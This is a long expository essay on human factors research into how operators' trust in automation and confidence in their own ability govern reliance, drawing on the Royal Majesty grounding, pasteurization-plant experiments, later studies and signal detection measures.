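# Operators' beliefs about their own ability and about automation: how they govern reliance and how design can correct them

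## The operator's choice and the argument for correcting beliefs

An officer on watch on a ship's bridge can leave the steering to the autopilot or take the helm. The autopilot follows a programmed track for hours and corrects for wind and current. An officer steering by hand tires, but can notice a buoy in the wrong place and act on it. Which of the two will do better depends on the water, the weather and the state of the equipment, and the officer seldom has data on how well either performs under those conditions. The officer therefore decides based on beliefs about what the autopilot can do and what he or she can do without it.

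Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined choices of this kind in aircraft, ships, factories and cars, and more recently among people who use AI systems. They would call the officer an *operator*, a person who can do a task manually or give it to automation, and who is responsible for the result. *Automation* is a machine or program that does a task a person could do, or advises on one. Examples include an autopilot, a controller in a chemical plant and an AI system that suggests a diagnosis. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, defines automation about as broadly and includes technology that only selects or transforms information.

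A *mental model* is an operator's working picture of what a system can do, how it does it and under which conditions. People also have mental models of themselves. Either kind can be wrong, and both should be compared with *measured capability*, which is performance on stated tasks, under stated conditions, scored against a known right answer. "This receiver gives positions to within 100 metres while it has satellite signals" describes a capability that can be measured, whereas "this receiver is accurate" is too vague to test. The more specific description also lets the operator know to stop relying on the receiver when it loses the signals.

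*Trust* is the attitude that the automation will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, where the operator doesn't know exactly what the machine will do and has something to lose. Lee and See argue that trust guides people most when the automation is too complex to understand completely and when no procedure covers the situation. *Self-confidence* is the operator's belief in their own ability to do the task without the automation. *Reliance* is the behaviour of using the automation or following its advice.

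Reliance can go wrong in two directions, for which Parasuraman and Riley, in a paper of 1997, supplied the usual names. *Misuse* is relying on automation where one should not. *Disuse* is failing to rely on it where one should. The "should" depends on both parties. Automation that gets 80 per cent of cases right is worth using for an operator who gets 60 per cent right alone, and a poor bargain for one who gets 95. A mediocre machine is therefore no proof of misuse, and an excellent one is no proof that the operator who switches it off has made a mistake. (The two terms also treat reliance as a switch, on or off. Lee and See admit that this simplifies: real automation often has many modes, and people rely on it by degrees.)

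### From belief to behaviour

Researchers have used the word "trust" for different things. In some of the definitions that Lee and See collected, trust is an expectation, such as the expectation that one can rely on another's word. In the most widely used definition, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published in 1995, it is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. In others, it is the act of relying on another party, or the vulnerability that results.

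To sort these out, Lee and See use a framework that Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein developed in the 1970s to explain why people act as they do. It has four steps. A person first forms beliefs from the information they have and from past experience. Those beliefs lead to an attitude, which is a feeling for or against something. The attitude inclines the person towards an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow.

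The officer has watched the autopilot hold its track on twenty crossings and believes that it will do so tonight. He trusts it, meaning that he is at ease leaving the ship to it. He intends to leave it engaged until the harbour approach, but he may not do so if, for example, it takes too long to set up or traffic gives him no time to engage it. Trust comes between what he believes about the autopilot and what he intends to do with it.

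Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. If trust were defined as reliance, an overloaded operator who switches on a controller she distrusts because she has no hand free would count as trusting it, and a colleague who leaves a reliable controller off because setting it up takes longer than the job would count as distrusting it. Both descriptions would be false, and a designer who acted on them would try to fix the wrong problem. Such a definition would confuse trust with other influences that Lee and See name, including workload, self-confidence and situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what is going on around them).

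Distinguishing trust from reliance also makes the relationship between them testable. People tend to rely on automation they trust and to reject automation they do not trust. This would be true by definition if trust meant reliance, but because the two are distinct, it is a finding that could have turned out otherwise.

A display or training course meant to improve reliance acts on operators' beliefs, at the start of the chain, but its results appear in their behaviour, at the end. The effect can be lost at any step in between. An operator may even know which option is better and still choose the worse one (an *intent error*).

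Following earlier work by Lee and Neville Moray, Lee and See divide the beliefs at the start of the chain into beliefs about performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether its method suits the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). An operator can be right about one and ignorant of another. In particular, an operator learns little about the automation's process from seeing it perform well for years.

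### A grounded ship and a distrusted control room

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), and the accident has become a standard case of misuse. Soon after departure, the cable to the GPS receiver's antenna came apart. The receiver fell back on dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and compass heading and ignores drift from wind and current. It signalled the change with one second of chirps and a few small letters on a screen in the chart room, behind the console where the officers worked. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark because they expected a GPS receiver to send only GPS positions.

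The autopilot steered by these estimates for more than 30 hours. (Lee and See give 24, but the times in the accident report add up to more.) The map on the radar display showed the ship on its track throughout. The officers plotted their position by hand every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the same receiver, so each plot repeated the error. The bridge also had an independent radio navigation system, but the second officer, who had the watch that evening, did not use it to check the GPS.

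He had other warnings. Lookouts reported red lights that are not normally visible from the proper lane. He told the master he had sighted a buoy when he had not, later explaining that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The lookouts then reported blue and white water dead ahead. He switched from the autopilot to manual steering only when the ship veered without warning. About five minutes later the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, some 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

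The NTSB infers from the officers' testimony and conduct that they "may have believed" that three and a half years of reliable GPS had made a second source of position unnecessary. Its statement of probable cause lists the officers' overreliance along with the cruise line's failure to train them, faults in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on what he saw and heard. Parasuraman and Riley call part of this *abuse*, which occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how that affects the people who must work with it.

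The usual example of disuse comes from paper mills. In the 1980s Shoshana Zuboff, of Harvard Business School, studied workplaces that were introducing computers, including three paper mills. Lee and See cite her 1988 book for the case of operators who rejected automatic controllers and so undermined the controllers' potential benefits. The operators had learned over years to judge pulp at first hand, and now had to watch a screen instead. A review of the book, *I wouldn’t bank on IT*, recounts the "crisis of trust" that followed, in which operators wondered what the symbols on the screen meant and what pressing a button did on the floor. In the terms of the chain, they lacked beliefs about process, and a good record alone would not have given them those beliefs.

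The mills are weaker evidence of disuse than the ship is of misuse. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, Zuboff cared less about what the computers produced than about how it felt to work with them, so her account is better evidence that operators distrusted the machines than that their distrust was mistaken. The same review mentions other workers who came to rely on the computer completely and could no longer recognise a problem on the floor unless it showed on their screens. Disuse and misuse can evidently develop together under the same new technology.

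### What it takes for a belief to be accurate

Overtrust and distrust are both failures of *calibration*, which is how closely a belief about ability matches measured capability. An operator who expects an alarm to be right nine times in ten is well calibrated if it is, and overtrusts it if it is right only six times in ten. Lee and See define calibration for trust in automation, but the same comparison works for self-confidence. An inspector who expects to catch 90 per cent of faults and catches 70 per cent has overestimated herself by 20 percentage points. The comparison is most direct when people state their belief as an expected score. If they instead rate their trust on a seven-point scale, the researcher has to decide what percentage accuracy a "5" should correspond to.

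Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, apply the idea to AI systems that act as assistants or co-workers. They think Lee and See's model needs additions for machines that hold conversations and exert social influence, but they keep its core definition that trust is calibrated when belief matches actual trustworthiness.

Calibration on average is not enough, however. *Resolution* is how well a belief separates the cases or conditions in which capability is high from those in which it is low. Imagine a program that reads 95 per cent of clear scans correctly and 55 per cent of blurred ones, with equal numbers of each. A radiologist who expects 75 per cent from it on every scan is exactly right on average and has no resolution at all. If she reads 80 per cent of both kinds correctly herself, her belief tells her never to use the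 program, and she scores 80. A colleague of equal skill who knew the two separate figures would take the program's answer on clear scans and her own on blurred ones, and would score 87.5. (The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any case in which the better option changes from one kind of task to another.)

*Specificity* concerns what the belief is about. When functional specificity is high, an operator's trust follows the abilities of particular functions and modes. On the *Royal Majesty*, the autopilot steered as programmed, but the positions it received were wrong. An officer with functionally specific trust could have doubted the positions while still trusting the steering, whereas one who trusted "the navigation system" as a whole would not have doubted either until the ship ran aground.

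Trust with high temporal specificity follows changes in capability from moment to moment, and the officers' error is clearest here. They were right that the system had been reliable for three and a half years, and the NTSB describes it as highly reliable and accurate over that time, but on the night of 10 June it was off by 17 miles. A long good record makes this mistake easier because it gives the operator less and less reason to check.

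### The argument in five premises

Lee and See argue that designers and trainers should aim for good calibration, high resolution and high specificity, because these can reduce both misuse and disuse. The steps below extend their argument to operators' beliefs about themselves.

1. Beliefs drive the choice. Operators decide whether to use automation largely by what they believe about its ability and about their own.
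2. These beliefs depart from measured capability, often enough and far enough to lead operators to the worse option.
3. Design can bring the beliefs closer to measured capability. Design here includes displays, alarms, feedback on past results and training.
4. Closer beliefs change reliance: operators who see the abilities more accurately use the automation more where it is better and less where it is worse.
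5. Changed reliance improves *joint performance*, the results of the operator and the automation working together.

The *Royal Majesty* illustrates the argument for correcting beliefs. Its GPS receiver had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer never connected one. The NTSB concludes that a loud alarm would have alerted the officers to the fault shortly after the ship left Bermuda. They would presumably have stopped believing the GPS positions, turned to the other navigation system and passed the shoal at a safe distance. The argument is persuasive for a fault that an alarm can announce in a single word. It is less obvious what would serve the same purpose for a program that is somewhat worse on blurred scans, or for a radiologist who is somewhat worse than she thinks. Several times that evening, the second officer also received information that should have changed his mind, but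 he kept trusting the map.

Each premise depends on the ones before it, so if one fails, the later ones no longer apply. Each also needs its own kind of evidence. A questionnaire can show that a display has changed what operators believe, but it takes a record of their choices to show that they rely on the machine differently, and performance scores to show that they do better as a result. The following sections test the premises in order, starting with whether beliefs influence the operator's choice at all.

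## Weighing trust in the automation against confidence in oneself

In the early 1990s John Lee and Neville Moray put people in charge of a simulated pasteurization plant to see when they would hand control to a machine and when they would take it back. Pasteurization heats a liquid such as milk to make it safe. Too little heat leaves harmful microbes alive, and too much spoils the product. The simulated plant had three automatic controllers, and operators could use them or work by hand. (This is the same Lee who later wrote the trust review with See.)

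*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with the plant, and Lee and Moray published papers on this work in 1992 and 1994. Operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control as they worked, and Lee recorded how they divided the work between the two. He also introduced transient and continuous faults. In the first experiment, the effect of a fault on operators' trust spread over several trials.

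In the second experiment, Lee compared the ratings with what the operators did. Trust and self-confidence together corresponded to their division of work between themselves and the controllers. To describe how this changed over time, he used a time-series model, which predicts each value in a sequence partly from the values before it. In simplified form, a model of this kind looks like this:

*use now = a × previous use + b × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias + chance*

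The number *a* represents inertia, people's tendency to keep doing what they were doing. The number *b* measures how strongly use responds to the difference between the two ratings. The personal bias is an operator's standing inclination towards or away from automation.

Suppose that *a* is 0.6, *b* is 5 and the bias is 10. An operator who used the controller for 50 per cent of the last trial, and who rates her trust at 7 and her self-confidence at 5, will use it for 30 + 10 + 10 = 50 per cent of this one. Then a fault brings her trust down to 4. Her use falls to 35 per cent in the next trial, then to 26, then to about 21, and would eventually settle at 12.5. Her opinion changed all at once, but her behaviour takes several trials to catch up. (The numbers are invented.)

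Lee's model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in the use of the three controllers. It also described operators' behaviour in a third experiment with different faults, where their personal biases matched their general attitudes to automation. These percentages are high for research on human behaviour, but they are for the whole model, which includes inertia and bias as well as the ratings of trust and self-confidence. If an operator leaves a controller on for 80 per cent of every trial, inertia and bias will predict that almost perfectly whatever he thinks of the controller. The ratings alone could account for much less of the variation.

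Lee and See describe a later experiment with the same kind of plant, in which Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) let operators delegate control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another person. Both were the same controller. Trust was more strongly related to delegation when operators believed the controller was a machine.

### The comparison rule

What most later work took from the plant is a simple rule. Let *T* be the operator's trust in the automation and *S* the operator's self-confidence, both on the same scale:

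*D = T − S*

The operator uses the automation when *D* is above zero and works by hand when it is below zero. Researchers usually treat this as a tendency, with use becoming more likely as *D* grows.

The rule is easier to compare with measured capability if *T* and *S* are treated as expected success rates, although this is a simplification because trust is an attitude rather than a belief. Suppose an operator gets 70 per cent of tasks right and the automation gets 85 per cent right, but she believes that she gets 80 per cent right and the automation 75. *D* is −5, so she works by hand and makes 30 errors in every 100 tasks, when the automation would have made 15. Her choice is sensible given her beliefs, but it is an *appraisal error*, a bad choice that comes from misjudging which option performs better.

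Correcting either of her beliefs would be enough to make her prefer the automation. If she learned that it is right 85 per cent of the time, she would rate it above herself, even while still believing that she is right 80 per cent of the time. She would also prefer it if she learned that she is right only 70 per cent of the time, because she believes the automation is right 75 per cent of the time.

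Correcting only one of an operator's beliefs can make his choice worse. A second operator has the same true ability and the same automation, but believes that he gets 90 per cent right and the automation 95. Both estimates are too high, but he correctly chooses the automation. If a trainer then shows him the automation's true record of 85 per cent but doesn't correct his view of himself, he will think he is more accurate than the automation. He will switch to manual work and double his errors.

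| Belief about self | Belief about automation | Choice | Errors per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | by hand | 30 |
| 90% | 95% | automation | 15 |
| 90% | 85% (corrected) | by hand | 30 |
| 70% (corrected) | 95% | automation | 15 |
| 70% (corrected) | 85% (corrected) | automation | 15 |

A little algebra shows why. Write each belief as the true ability plus an error, and the rule becomes

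*D = (true advantage of the automation) + (error about the automation − error about oneself)*

Only the difference between the two errors affects the choice. The second operator overestimates the automation by 10 points and himself by 20, so he sees the automation's true advantage of 15 points as only 5, and *D* is +5. Once the trainer corrects his belief about the automation, nothing offsets his 20-point overestimate of himself, and *D* falls to −5. In general, where the automation is better, correcting only the belief about the automation will lead to the wrong choice whenever operators overestimate themselves by more than the automation's true advantage.

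Correcting only self-confidence can do harm too. An operator might think she gets 60 per cent right and the automation 65, when the true figures are still 70 and 85. She uses the automation. If a supervisor corrects her estimate of herself to 70, she will think she is better than the automation and start to work by hand, which will lower accuracy from 85 per cent to 70.

Designers can publish a machine's accuracy much more easily than they can tell each operator his or her own. If they correct only beliefs about the machine, operators' trust in it may become better calibrated while their decisions about when to rely on it get worse.

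The rule also gives an operator who trusts both the machine and herself the same *D* as one who trusts neither, although their situations are very different. It doesn't help an operator who expects both options to fail. Lee and See mention drivers in this position, who had little trust in automated hazard signs and little confidence in themselves. This double bind increased their workload.

### Warehouses, hostile ships and faces

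Several researchers have tested the rule outside the pasteurization plant. De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis (2003) let people plan routes by hand or with an automatic planner. According to Patton's (2023) summary in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, people used the planner more when it was more reliable and when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence. Those who planned badly by hand were no more likely to use it than those who planned well.

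Patton ran three experiments. In the first, about 150 undergraduates watched trucks fill with packages and had three seconds to dispatch each full one, while also matching barcodes on the other half of the screen. An alert could tell them when to dispatch a truck, and it was right on 13 of 15 trials. After trying the task with and without the alert, they chose twice whether to have it on for the next block.

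People who never chose the alert trusted it less than the others did, but those who chose it once trusted it about as much as those who chose it twice. Self-confidence differed across all three groups and was highest among people who never chose the alert and lowest among those who chose it twice. The gap between self-confidence and trust also differed across all three. This is what the rule predicts, but Patton collected the ratings after each choice, to avoid drawing attention to trust beforehand, so the block people had just completed could have shaped their answers.

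She also made the barcodes harder to tell apart. Performance fell on both tasks, from 63 to 57 per cent for the trucks, and people reported a higher workload. Their self-confidence hardly changed (6.6 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale, a difference that chance could explain), and neither did their use of the alert. This is what one would expect if beliefs drive the choice, because people who felt about as able as before had no new reason to ask for help.

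Students who had learned the task by hand before trying the alert chose it more often than those who had started with the alert. This result fits less well, because the gap between trust and self-confidence was the same in both groups. Patton suggests that doing the work unaided first made the benefit of the alert more obvious. Recognizing that benefit may be a belief of some kind, but the ratings she collected did not capture it.

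In the second experiment, 50 participants looked for a hostile ship that was hunting or shadowing their own among 5, 10, 15 or 20 others. An automatic aid that highlighted suspects raised correct identifications from 26 to 43 per cent. Use of the aid correlated at .27 with trust minus self-confidence, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. Patton counts this as support, but it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and trust alone had almost as strong a correlation (.25). How well people performed without the aid had practically no relationship with how often they used it (.007).

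In the third experiment, with 86 participants, Patton tried to change how difficult the task felt without changing how difficult it was. Everyone searched among 15 ships, but one group had just searched among 2 and the other among 28. She expected the 15-ship search to seem harder after 2 than after 28, but the groups rated its difficulty at 3.97 and 4.15 on a five-point scale, a difference well within chance. Their use of the aid did not differ reliably either. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when perceived difficulty changes and objective difficulty stays the same.

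With 2 ships, people used the aid on 45 per cent of trials, and their trust in it was slightly below their self-confidence. With 15 ships, use rose to 78 per cent and trust was almost a full point above self-confidence. Going up to 28 ships made little further difference to either. Trust overtook self-confidence as use jumped, as the rule predicts, though the task had also become much harder. However, individuals who rated the task as more difficult did not tend to use the aid more (a correlation of −.009).

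Across the whole experiment, trust minus self-confidence correlated .32 with use of the aid, compared with .12 for trust alone and −.28 for self-confidence alone. But on the easy searches, with only 2 ships on the screen, the correlation for the difference dropped to .05, so it barely predicted who used the aid.

In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) showed 160 people pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. After 40 pairs without help, participants learned that a simulated face-recognition system would give its answer on the next 40, and that it was right 95 per cent of the time. An advantage of the study is that participants rated their trust in the system and their confidence in themselves, from 0 to 10, before using it.

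Average accuracy rose from 82 to 91 per cent. Carragher and colleagues measured each person's gain as a share of the improvement possible for them, so someone who went from 26 correct answers out of 40 to 33 had made half the possible gain. This gain correlated .32 with trust minus self-confidence, compared with .18 for trust alone and −.17 for self-confidence alone. These correlations don't measure reliance directly, but the system was so much better than most participants that following it more often would usually raise their scores. That is probably why people who trusted the system more relative to themselves tended to gain more.

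People who thought the system would do better than them achieved a median 60 per cent of their possible gain, compared with 22 per cent for those who thought they would do better than the system. The two groups had been about equally accurate without help.

### When people use an aid they think is worse than themselves

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) tested the rule directly and found little support for it. Eighty students in Tel Aviv played quality inspectors who sorted faulty products from intact ones by the length of bars on a screen. Half had an aid that was better at the task than they were, and half had a worse one. The researchers measured performance as *sensitivity*, the ability to tell faulty products from intact ones, on which guessing scores 0. The students scored 1.79 by themselves, the better aid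 2.6 and the worse aid 1.05.

After training with the worse aid, students rated their trust in it at 2.5 out of 5, below students' average confidence of 3.5 in their own work. If people relied on an aid only when they trusted it more than themselves, these students would have ignored it. They still followed it part of the time, and their sensitivity fell to about 1.6, lower than it had been without any aid. Trust correlated with their willingness to accept the aid's "pass" signals (.31), but not with their willingness to follow its "sort out" signals. Self-confidence correlated with neither.

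Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat an aid as a team-mate. They feel they should take some of its advice because someone has provided it to help them, but also that they should contribute something themselves, even when the aid is better. Patton attributes the result to individual differences and says it shows only that the rule is an imperfect predictor. This explanation is weak because the pattern appears in the group averages.

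A better defence of the comparison rule is that it describes how people choose between two options, and people who are free to combine the two often will. In the plant and the warehouse, people chose between two ways of working. In the inspection task they couldn't turn the aid off, and every picture came with a recommendation that they could weigh along with what they saw. This defence preserves the rule for autopilots and automatic controllers but limits its scope, because much modern automation, including AI systems that suggest answers, gives advice of the kind the students received.

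### Trust ratings are poor predictors of use

The most serious objection is that people's stated trust in automation is, on average, only weakly correlated with their use of it. Patton's dissertation reviews studies that measured both how much people said they trusted automation and how much they used or followed it. Across 25 correlations, the mean was .15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2 per cent of the differences in use. (The discussion of the same review gives .13.) The correlations ranged from −.23 to .71, and the highest comes from an experiment with only six people.

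Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reached the same conclusion about differences between people. They also compared experiments that varied the automation's reliability and found that better reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. A designer who judged an improvement in reliability by the trust ratings would therefore overestimate how much it increased use.

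A small US Army study suggests the same is true of professionals. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 military aviators perform four simulated flight tasks at once, each with automation they could turn on. Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust technology nor their trust in this automation predicted how they used it. They were more likely to turn it on for tracking and resource management, and more likely to accept a prompt to use it when their workload was high.

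Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, tracked people's trust in automation and use of it over time. They analysed data from 80 people who judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, when the true ratio was 51 to 49. Each person gave an answer, saw the automation's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Over six blocks of 50 images, the automation's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent for half of the people and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the rest. They measured dependence as the share of disagreements in which people changed their answer to match the automation's.

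Dependence moved with reliability, in opposite directions in the two groups. The changes were modest, at 2 or 3 percentage points per block, and neither trend was significant alone, though the difference between them was. Neither trust nor self-confidence changed reliably in either group, even though people rated both every ten images. *D* can't change if *T* and *S* stay the same, yet people's behaviour changed.

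### What the weak correlations leave standing

Most of the correlations in Patton's review compare one person with another, whereas Lee's model describes how a person's behaviour changes over time, and the two relationships can easily differ. For example, one operator's trust might rise from 6 to 8 over a week while her use of a controller rises from 10 to 30 per cent. A colleague's trust might rise from 3 to 5 while his use rises from 60 to 80 per cent. Both use the controller more as their trust grows, but the more trusting operator uses it less than her colleague does, perhaps because she is far more confident of her own skill, or because she gives higher numbers on questionnaires.

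Something like this must have happened in the pasteurization plant. Patton's review lists three negative correlations between trust and use (−.23, −.18 and −.17) from Lee and Moray's 1992 paper, which had 18 participants. The work that produced the comparison rule is therefore also among the results that least support the idea that people who trust automation more use it more. However, the defence doesn't cover the study by Holland and colleagues, which followed the same people over time and still found that their trust ratings didn't move with their behaviour.

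The correlations in the review also leave out self-confidence, which the rule compares with trust. Including it raised the correlation with use from .12 to .32 in Patton's third experiment, and the correlation with improvement from .18 to .32 in the face-matching study. Still, a correlation of .32 accounts for only about 10 per cent of the differences between people, and in Patton's second experiment self-confidence added almost nothing. The correlations may be low partly because subtracting one imprecise rating from another combines the imprecision of both. Patton therefore also asked people directly whether the automation was better than they were, which is closer to the question an operator has to settle.

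The ratings may also miss the beliefs that guide the action. Holland and colleagues used the statement "I can trust the automated detection system", which measures a person's opinion of the system in general. But a person deciding whether to change an answer needs to judge whether the system is right about this image and how sure she is of what she just saw. These beliefs can vary from image to image while her general opinion stays the same.

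This could explain the result. When the automation is perfect, its answers differ from people's only on images they got wrong, and they probably felt less sure of those answers. When its answers are random, they also conflict with many correct answers that people felt sure of. Someone who gives way only when unsure would therefore follow a reliable system more often than an unreliable one, without changing her mind about the system. Holland and colleagues did not ask how sure people were of each answer, so this explanation is speculative.

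Trust may also show in how closely people watch the automation, rather than in whether they use it. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators checked the controllers they distrusted more often. Patton's review finds the same tendency in eye-movement studies, where the mean correlation between trust and monitoring is −.31, about twice as strong as the one between trust and use. An overloaded operator may have to leave a controller on, but she can still monitor it.

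A correlation, however strong, cannot show that beliefs cause the choice to use automation, because use can also change beliefs. People learn about automation by using it, and Thomas Sheridan suggested in 1989 that they come to trust what they depend on because they want to be able to trust it. The better test is to change people's beliefs while the machine stays the same. Lee and See describe an experiment in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect. Patton's review cites Bowden and colleagues (2021), who manipulated the perceived reliability of an automated system without relying on a change in its actual reliability, and found that both trust and use followed perceived reliability.

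The causal evidence is more limited for beliefs about oneself. Schwark and colleagues (2010) found that people agreed with an automated system more often when told that a task would be difficult, whether or not it was. That is consistent with a loss of self-confidence, but Patton points out that the researchers never checked whether people saw the task as harder. Her own attempt to fill the gap failed because everyone found searching among 15 ships about equally hard.

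## What measured performance says and why it seldom decides the choice

Operators can seldom decide whether to rely on automation by comparing its measured accuracy with their own. If the automation gets 85 per cent of cases right and the operator gets 70, she should let it do the work, whatever she thinks of it or of herself. But one of the two figures is usually missing, and the other may come from conditions unlike the ones she faces.

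### Accuracy, errors, sensitivity and time

*Accuracy* is the share of all cases that a person or machine gets right. It is easy to understand, but it misleads when one kind of case is rare. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 products on a line are faulty. A broken machine that passes every product is 95 per cent accurate. An inspector who catches 45 of the faulty products and wrongly rejects 95 intact ones is only 90 per cent accurate, even though the machine catches no faulty products at all.

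Counting the two kinds of error separately corrects this. A *miss* is a faulty product that gets through inspection, and a *false alarm* is an intact one that the inspector rejects. She misses 10 per cent of the faults, while the broken machine misses all of them.

An inspector can always reduce misses by rejecting more products, at the price of more false alarms. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions of this kind, therefore separates the ability to tell cases apart from the readiness to call a case faulty. Its measure of ability is *sensitivity*, or *d′*:

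*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

The hit rate is the share of faults caught. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 90 per cent 1.28 and 10 per cent −1.28. The inspector's hit rate of 90 per cent and false-alarm rate of 10 per cent give her a *d′* of 2.56. A colleague who rejects products at the slightest doubt catches 98 per cent of the faults but throws out 31 per cent of the intact products. His *d′* is 2.55, so he can tell the products apart about as well as she can, yet his accuracy on this line is only 70 per cent. A supervisor could close most of the gap in accuracy by asking him to be less cautious, but that would not help an inspector who can't see the faults.

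The scale also makes some earlier figures easier to understand. The students in Wiczorek and Meyer's inspection task had a sensitivity of 1.79 working alone. Someone with that sensitivity who made both kinds of error equally often would judge about 81 per cent of cases correctly. On the same assumption, the better aid would be right in about 90 per cent of cases and the worse one in about 70 per cent.

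*Time to complete* matters wherever delay causes problems, and it should include the time spent setting up the automation and checking its work. A program that drafts a letter in one minute saves no time if the operator needs six minutes to check the letter and could have written it in five.

These scores hold only for the tasks and conditions that produced them. If half the products on the line were faulty, the cautious inspector's accuracy would rise from 70 to 84 per cent with no change in his skill. Patton's students dispatched fewer trucks correctly when the barcodes on the other half of the screen became harder to match, although the trucks were the same. Automation's performance also varies, and Lee and See list bad weather and poor maintenance among the things that can degrade it.

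### The missing score for unaided work

To check her choice, an operator needs a score for the automation and one for her own unaided work on the same kind of case. The automation's score is easier to get because a manufacturer can run a program through a thousand test cases once and give every buyer the result. Operators differ from one another and change with practice, so each needs a separate test, which takes time away from normal work. Testing operators is therefore easy to skip, and once the automation handles most of the work, there may be little unaided performance left to score.

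Researchers can measure unaided performance by having participants answer before they see the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of people who made decisions with AI advice. In 20 of them, participants answered first, which gave an unaided score on the same cases. The review included only studies that scored reliance objectively, so it doesn't show how often employers have people answer first. At work, people often receive the advice together with the case.

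Work logs are a poor way to compare operators with automation, because operators choose which cases to handle themselves. If a plant's operators leave a controller on for routine batches and take over when something looks wrong, the logs might show a success rate of 98 per cent for the controller and 80 per cent for the operators. But the operators took the difficult batches, on which the controller might have managed only 60 per cent. A manager who concluded from the logs that operators should stop intervening could therefore make performance worse.

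### Why the figures don't reach the decision

An operator who has both scores still has to decide about a single case, and the scores are averages over many. She could look up the record for similar cases, but the more closely she matches the conditions, the fewer cases she has. Sorting 1,000 past uses by four yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it was night and whether it was raining, produces 16 groups of about 62 uses each if the uses are evenly spread. In a group that size, a measured reliability of 90 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. A rare and dangerous combination of conditions will have far fewer uses.

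It is also unclear how to group situations. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trust in automated vehicles* that researchers have no agreed definition of a "situation" from the operator's point of view. They expect drivers to differ over when one situation ends and which situations are alike.

Operators often learn the outcome of a decision too late to help, or never learn it. A bank officer who turns down an applicant on a program's advice will not find out whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. The officers on the *Royal Majesty* plotted their position every hour for more than 30 hours without learning that any of the plots was wrong.

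Operators usually see automation through a display because they can't observe the machine itself. Lee and See collect several findings in which the appearance of information changed people's trust or behaviour without any obvious link to capability. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. A research article seemed more trustworthy with a formal photograph of its author and less trustworthy with an informal one. Designers can also use a display to show how well a system has performed, but operators looking at an ordinary screen may have little to judge by except its appearance.

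With some kinds of automation, operators who work by hand lose even this evidence. Lee and See contrast a program that highlights possible targets with a controller that runs a pump. An operator who ignores the highlighting still sees it and can check whether it was right, but one who runs the pump by hand learns nothing about what the controller would have done. Lee and See suggest that this may be one reason trust does not fully recover when a faulty controller improves.

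### Twenty uses without a failure

Without a reliable score, operators have to go by what they have seen. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, built a computer model of people deciding whether to use an automated assistant in a visual search task for drone operators. The model learns from individual past experiences, and its estimate of reliability resembles the ratings people gave. This resemblance is a reason to examine how many experiences people draw on, though it doesn't prove that they estimate reliability the same way.

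If automation succeeds with probability *r* on each use, independently of the other uses, the chance of *n* uses in a row without a failure is *rⁿ*.

| Uses in a row without a failure | 99% reliable | 95% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 12% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 0.5% |

Automation that is 95 per cent reliable completes twenty uses without a failure 36 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for automation that is 90 per cent reliable. After such a run, an operator who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should favour 95 per cent by about three to one. This leaves a one-in-four chance that the reliability is only 90 per cent, in which case the automation fails twice as often as she thinks.

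She could wait for a longer run without a failure, but she would need 55 uses in a row to be 95 per cent sure, and automation that is 95 per cent reliable gets through 55 uses without failing only about 6 per cent of the time. Most operators with good automation will therefore never see the record that would convince them. Counting failures works better, but she would need about 290 uses to keep the risk of mistaking either reliability for the other to 5 per cent, and she would have to recognise and remember every failure. The same arithmetic applies to her own unaided work, and she may have done very little of that recently.

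Real experience is usually less informative than the table suggests, because failures tend to cluster. A receiver that has lost its satellite signals is wrong on every use until someone repairs it, and a thousand good positions beforehand show only how it performs when it has those signals. Walker and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should measure drivers' experience by how many distinct situations they have met, not by hours or kilometres.

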